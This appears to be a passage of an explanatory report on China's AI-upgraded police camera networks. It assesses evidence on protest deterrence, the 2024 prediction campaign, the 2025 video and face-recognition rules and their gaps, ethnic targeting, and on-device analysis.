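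Richer places can afford more technology and may have fewer protests for unrelated reasons. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* reports that the researchers accounted for differences in wealth and reached the same result. Beraja concludes that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest".

The study's abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The data include about 1,320 events a year, or fewer than one for every two counties. If cameras prevented a fifth of them, for example, there would be about 265 fewer events a year nationwide, or one fewer in an average county every 11 years. This could matter a great deal to the government, since a single large protest can spread, but residents of most counties would hardly notice.

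GDELT is a weak measure of unrest because it includes only events that somebody reported. If a local government responds to a protest by buying cameras and pressuring journalists, recorded protests may fall even if people protest as often as before. The authorities may also send more police, detain organisers or settle the complaint that caused the protest. This makes it difficult for a study of this kind to separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of everything else officials do at the same time.

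Chance can also make the cameras look effective. A town that normally has one protest a quarter and suddenly has five will probably have fewer the next quarter, whether or not it buys cameras. Comparing it with towns that had a similar rise in protests but bought none reduces this problem.

Despite these problems, the study is the strongest evidence on how police cameras affect protest in China. It covers the whole country over several years and tests an explanation, while the police figures from Hangzhou and Hong Kong have no comparison group. But its contracts end in 2019, and Hikvision first released its large models in 2023, so the effect that Beraja and colleagues found did not depend on text search or multimodal models.

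No published study appears to measure what the new generation has done to protest or crime. For crime, a researcher could start with districts that upgraded at different times and compare their changes with those in similar districts that had not yet done so:

$$E=(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})-(K_{\text{after}}-K_{\text{before}})$$

Here *C* is the number of crimes in an upgraded district and *K* is the number in a comparison district. Suppose crime falls from 1,000 cases to 840 in the upgraded district and from 1,000 to 880 in the comparison district. The police could truthfully announce a 16 percent drop, but the estimated effect of the upgrade would be a reduction of 40 cases, or 4 percent.

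Finding a fair comparison would be difficult. Olcott's insiders say the first new cameras went to areas around government and military sites, which already had more guards than an ordinary street. Better cameras may also raise the number of recorded crimes, because police see fights and thefts that nobody would have reported. A researcher would need a measure that does not depend on the police, such as a survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime.

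## Official aims, legal limits and human rights objections

Olcott traces the upgrade to a 2024 directive from Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, which called on police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing by building more advanced AI into surveillance technology. Olcott does not give the directive's exact date or quote it, so the article does not show what Wang wrote about cameras. Reports of police chiefs' speeches that year provide some of the missing detail.

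### The 2024 campaign for prevention

In January 2024 Wang told police chiefs from across China to modernise their work. Xinhua's *China's police chief stresses modernization of public security work* (2024) puts political security first among the goals he set.

*China's police pledge to build 'new quality combat capacity'* (The Star, 2024), whose title quotes Wang's slogan, gives the fullest account of the campaign. Officials at the January meeting decided that local forces would use more big data to support frontline officers, and provincial and city forces then promised to get better at predicting risks. The ministry's examples were phone scams, offshore gambling, political rumours, "harmful" online information and subversion by "hostile forces". Most of these happen online or by phone, so street cameras are of little use against them.

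The Star describes only one camera project, in which police in Lanzhou monitored 494 cameras around a residential compound from a central command room. Wang's deputy Qi Yanjun, who is also Beijing's police chief, gave the campaign a more political aim, saying the capital should uphold "the security bottom line of not having large-scale public gatherings". Qi presumably meant unauthorised gatherings, since Beijing holds concerts and football matches.

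Wang also asked a national police technology conference to develop and use more new equipment, according to an article on the investment site Webull that gives no year. The equipment could include cameras, but also drones or radios.

The ministry's technical guidance deals with cameras more directly. Shanghai's City Eye requirements, from 2022 or later, cite a ministry guide to building and using intelligent police video. According to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau, yearly inspections under the guide check whether a force has combined its video systems. Officers should be able to use one portal to watch live video, look up pictures of faces and vehicles, and receive alerts about listed people and cars. The old network already had these functions. The bureau does not mention text search, large models or prediction when describing the guide.

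Prediction was an official aim long before 2024. Human Rights Watch's *China police big data systems violate privacy, target dissent* (2017) describes police databases meant to "alert and warn" officers about people's future activities. One warning sign was a person with a local home often staying in a local hotel. In 2015 Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw the police and courts for the Party, praised big data for finding order "in fragmented information". William Zheng's *Chinese law enforcers told use AI, big data to improve security* reports that Chen Yixin, a later Party security official, wanted AI and more surveillance to curb "major social incidents".

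Some police admit they are still far from this goal. *Challenges and Reflections on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Cheng and Ye, 2024), written from the police bureau of the city of Yueqing, Zhejiang, describes the aim as moving from early warning to prediction. It finds, however, that forces often use AI only for isolated showcase projects. Because this criticism comes from inside a police force in a rich province, it is better evidence of the state of the work than ministers' slogans.

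### Attackers on no watch list

In November 2024, a man angry about his divorce settlement drove an SUV into a sports complex in Zhuhai, killing 35 people. China Leadership Monitor describes two more attacks within the next eight days. A former student stabbed eight people to death in Wuxi, and a driver with investment losses injured 30 people outside a primary school in Changde. The Japan Times (2025) reports that such "revenge on society" attacks killed 63 people and injured 166 in 2024.

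These attacks were frightening, but official figures show no general crime wave. Recorded criminal cases fell by 25.7 percent in 2024 (Qingyun Wang, *China records 26 percent drop in criminal cases*, *China Daily*, 2025).

Olcott presents the 2024 directive as a response to the rise in street violence. The November attacks may have sped up spending, but they cannot explain the campaign, which was already under way in January. The minister's reported response to the attacks focused less on cameras than on social conflicts. In Xinhua's *Senior official urges targeting root causes of security risks* (2024), Wang orders police to look for such conflicts and make sure that closing a case settles the dispute. Guangdong's government likewise promised to help resolve divorces and quarrels between neighbours. Semafor's *Government pushes censorship after Zhuhai car attacks* quotes a political scientist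 who called such steps "meaningless" because they ignore the unfairness that makes people lose faith in society.

Minxin Pei told Olcott that the violence had exposed "the limits of China's current surveillance apparatus". He argues that the old system reacts to events and is bad at understanding the intentions of people whom police are not already watching. Police have no reason to put a man with a bitter divorce but no criminal record on a watch list. Face recognition could have identified the Zhuhai driver at every junction and still given no warning.

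A behaviour alert doesn't need a person's name, so it can cover people who aren't on any list. But it can respond only to conduct that a camera can see, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds. A row of bollards would do more to stop the car. Even a proposal that its supporters call predictive has this limit. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patented method that combines cameras, sound sensors and official reports to flag an incident "as soon as it starts to develop", which is early detection rather than prediction.

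Police are more likely to find such a person in advance through written records than through cameras. Shanghai government requirements for police software include tools to find risky people, events and places, a scoring system for repeated emergency calls, and a library of signs that a dispute may turn dangerous. A couple whose quarrels had led to five calls might appear in such a system months before either of them did anything on camera.

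Shen (2024), in *Integrated Perception and Intelligent Applications of Video Image Big Data*, wants to combine video with other data to find missing people and prevent extreme acts by individuals. Shen, of the People's Public Security University in Beijing, proposes using Apriori, a standard algorithm that looks for facts that often occur together. It discards combinations that are too rare, then calculates for the rest

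$$\text{confidence}(A\rightarrow B)=\frac{n(A\text{ and }B)}{n(A)}$$

where *n* is the number of records. If 400 households had repeated emergency calls and 60 of them later had a serious assault, the rule linking the two would have a confidence of 15 percent. Police could use that to decide which families to visit. But a minimum of even 50 cases would discard mass attacks altogether, because no city has had that many to learn from.

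In an interview by Cheung (2024) about the book *The Sentinel State*, Pei attributes the Party's control less to face recognition than to its networks of informers and state workers. Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*, adds self-censorship as another source of control. If Pei is right, better cameras strengthen the less important part of the system. Informers may also miss a lonely man with a grievance, but a neighbour has some chance of hearing about the grievance.

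More surveillance also carries political risks. According to BNN Bloomberg's *China's lone wolf attacks pose challenge for Xi's security state* (2024), strict pandemic controls collapsed in late 2022 after nationwide protests.

### The two sets of rules from 2025

Two sets of national rules apply to the cameras. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), which cover video in public places. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the police ministry jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which cover identifying people by their faces.

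| | Video regulations | Face recognition measures |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 April 2025 | 1 June 2025 |
| Who may install equipment | Government departments on roads, bridges and squares, and operators in places such as stations, schools and shopping centres | Anyone for whom it is necessary to maintain public security, if the place is public |
| Where it is banned | Hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets, changing rooms and similar places | Private areas inside public places |
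| Notice | A conspicuous sign | A conspicuous sign, plus the operator's name, purpose and retention period |
| Retention | At least 30 days, then deletion once the footage has served its purpose | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Registration | With the county police, within 30 days of starting | With the provincial internet regulator, within 30 working days of storing 100,000 people's faces |

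In public places that the video regulations do not list, only someone with a duty to keep the place safe may install a camera. They do not have to register it or keep footage for 30 days. Anyone who puts a camera near a military zone or a secret government office must first get consent from the body that runs it.

The regulations also require local governments to use existing resources and avoid building the same thing twice. Consistent with this, some authorities have kept their old cameras and replaced the servers.

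Registration should give the police a count of public cameras, which researchers lack. Operators must report the number and type of their cameras and how long they keep footage. Beijing's police told operators of existing systems to register by 1 July 2025, through a ministry website or, for sensitive organisations, offline. The ministry has not published a total.

An organisation that installs cameras where it has no right to can be fined at most 20,000 yuan, roughly the price of two installed cameras in Changzhou. Other laws set heavier penalties for breaching data protection duties.

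### What the police may do

China's State Council presented the video regulations as a way to better protect privacy while safeguarding public security. The regulations restrict shops and landlords much more tightly than the police. State bodies may view and take footage from any video system the regulations cover to enforce the law or deal with emergencies. They must follow procedures set out in other laws and take no more than their duties require, but the regulations do not require approval from a judge or any other outside body.

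The police inspect other people's camera systems and also supervise their own officers through an internal process. A higher police authority or another competent department punishes abuses. Any person has the right to report an officer, but someone whom the police have looked up in secret will seldom know it happened.

The face recognition measures contain no blanket exemption for the police. But the duties to notify people, keep facial data inside the device and limit its retention do not apply where another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, excuses state bodies from giving notice if it would hinder their legal duties. The measures also forbid sending facial data out of the device "via the internet", but police cameras use a private network, so police lawyers could argue that the ban does not apply to them even without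 an exception.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) reports that regulators changed their 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the technology too much. The final measures do not apply to research or the training of algorithms, so a company that trains a recognition model on stored faces is not covered by them, though it is still subject to the general law on personal information.

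The video regulations require operators to record who viewed footage and why. Shanghai's police want their video watermarked with the viewer's name and the time so that they can trace leaks. This discourages officers from selling recordings, but it does little to prevent searches ordered by their superiors. Access is also broad, since City Eye must support 10,000 registered users on the network where officers can search for faces and trace movements, and another 50,000 who can watch video on mobile devices.

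### No rule for text search or behaviour alerts

Neither set of rules mentions text search or behaviour alerts. The video regulations define a camera system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, and leave out analysis. The face recognition measures apply only when software uses a face to identify someone, so they don't cover a search for a woman in a red hat, which uses her clothes, or a crowd alert, which uses a head count. They would apply if an officer then used the woman's picture to search for her face.

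General duties still apply to both functions. The video regulations require camera use to be "reasonable and moderate", and a lawyer could argue that searching a whole district for a vague description is neither. But no rule sets a minimum accuracy for alerts or limits how many people a typed search may cover. Neither text requires special approval for police to write new alerts in ordinary language, as police in Xuchang do.

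The deletion rule has a similar gap because it covers "video image information", which the regulations do not define. A feature vector computed from someone's coat and bag is not an image, and it may not count as facial information either, so police could arguably delete the video after a month and keep a searchable description of everyone in it.

### Searches without a suspect

Human rights groups object that generative AI and computer vision give the authorities an unprecedented ability to monitor behaviour on a large scale. Text search, unlike picture search, lets officers look for people without having a particular person in mind. For example, an officer could type "person holding a blank sheet of paper", the symbol of the 2022 protests, then use face search to identify the strangers who match.

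No public record shows police doing this, but Xuchang's police have asked for text search, and Shanghai's already keep files on people they cannot name. Similar software could also find a lost child from a parent's description, and companies prefer to mention uses of this kind. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that presenters at a police technology conference spoke of missing children and identity fraud, and that one suggested speech software could monitor police officers for misconduct.

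Hikvision told Olcott that its products "record the objective, real world" and make routine tasks more efficient by reducing manual review. The first claim fairly describes what a camera lens does, but it does not fit a text search that ranks the wrong woman first, or an alert for abnormal behaviour, which is a judgement that somebody trained or programmed the software to make.

The software does make police more efficient, as claimed, and that efficiency is the core of the objection. Manual review protected people's privacy because it was slow. Police would have spent 15 hours looking for the man with the broken bicycle only after a serious crime. If software like Xuchang's cuts the job to half an hour, including an officer's checks, the officer can do 30 searches in the time one used to take. Some will solve thefts that police would once have ignored. Others will concern people the police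 are interested in for political reasons, and the regulations largely let the police decide which searches are worth making.

Olcott notes that the camera networks have also improved road safety and the response to fires and floods, but gives no figures. Li and Xu (2024) write in *Video data security prevention system based on artificial intelligence* that video is widely used for flood control. These benefits are good reasons to have cameras, but they do not justify an index of faces, because software can spot smoke or a rising river without identifying anybody. Road safety is a harder case, because fining speeding drivers requires reading their number plates.

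### Ethnic targeting

Police use of cameras against ethnic minorities is well documented, and officials in the regions C4ADS studied use a stock phrase for software that identifies "non-Han persons". Human Rights Watch warned in 2017 that police databases tracked groups the authorities considered politically or socially threatening. The evidence about the newest AI mostly concerns language. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *The party's AI*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report, that the Chinese government was developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor text, audio and video, and had begun to test some. The state was paying for these models because commercial ones were not good enough at the languages.

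The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded that report, but the findings rest on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and the institute's own tests, which others can check.

The speech technology company iFlytek, which Ryan and colleagues identify as a major supplier to police and courts, says it protects users' privacy and wants to preserve minority languages. A good speech model can be used for both language preservation and surveillance, so the buyer's purpose matters more than the company's intentions. Ryan and colleagues report that the state's explicit purpose is monitoring and control.

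Text search could make ethnic targeting harder to detect. If a system uses a list of attributes, an inspector can check whether ethnicity is on it, and the supplier can remove that attribute. A multimodal model has no such list, and it may respond to an ethnic label that nobody programmed if captions in its training data named ethnic groups. A supplier could block certain words, but an officer could still search for a headscarf or a style of hat. I have found no documented case of police using text search in this way.

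Errors may also be harder to correct once a case reaches court. Ryan and colleagues describe a push for courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, which they think could weaken a defence lawyer's ability to appeal. Someone whom police found through a mistaken search might then have to challenge both the police software and the court's.

### Deterring protest

Qi's remark about gatherings is direct evidence that the police aim to prevent protest. Beraja and colleagues' study suggests that earlier purchases of face recognition helped them do so. No comparable evidence exists yet for text search or behaviour alerts.

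In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), Vanderbilt University's Wicked Problems Lab draws on leaked documents from inside Chinese companies to argue that AI can now profile individuals on a large scale and flag potential threats "before dissent emerges". Internal documents are good evidence of what a company wants to build or sell, but weaker evidence that the product picks the right people. An analysis published by the German research institute DGAP predicts that people in China will remain "highly inventive and unpredictable", particularly when officials' blunders cause them hardship.

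A crowd alert could nevertheless help police keep a gathering small without predicting anything. If it brings officers to a square when 30 people are there, another 300 may stay away. The same alert could prevent a crush like the one that killed 36 people on Shanghai's Bund on New Year's Eve 2014. The software does not distinguish between the two uses, and the rules do not require police to record which one they intended.

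Inaccurate cameras can still deter protest, because people may stay at home if they think a camera can recognise them. Even exaggerated advertising can therefore have this effect.

### Does on-device analysis protect privacy?

The argument that processing video in the camera protects privacy is that fewer recordings travel over the network and fewer people can watch them. Li and Xu note that video can be attacked while it is being sent or stored. The face recognition measures also favour keeping facial data in the device. In the most private design, a camera would compare each passing face with a short watch list, send an alert if one matched, and delete everything else, leaving no record of other passers-by.

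Police in Shanghai require their system to open a file on an unknown person within ten seconds of capturing their face, and to handle 15 million passers-by a day. The requirements repeat a principle from the ministry's 2020 instructions on tracking key persons, which is to connect all cameras, compare all feature vectors and collect all sightings.

Feature vectors are so small that police have little reason to delete them. A year of face records at Shanghai's planned volume takes up about 29 terabytes, which video from the city's 40,000 face-capture sites would fill in 24 minutes. The face records would also be far more useful than that video for following someone's movements over months.

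Chips in cameras make it cheaper to index people at many more places, but they are not the source of the problem, because central servers can build the same index. Nor do the chips necessarily keep video within the camera network. In a 2026 upgrade, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau plans a one-way channel to carry video streams from that network into the police's main data network. This will give the city more ways to use the video, in addition to the index.

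On balance, on-device analysis as Chinese police use it harms privacy more than it helps. The same chip could support a design that protects privacy, and a rule requiring cameras to delete every face that matches nobody would change this assessment. But to protect its list of key persons, the ministry forbids local forces to copy the decrypted feature vectors to any device outside the internal police network. A camera on a pole therefore cannot check passers-by against the national list itself and has to send a record of each of them to a machine that can.
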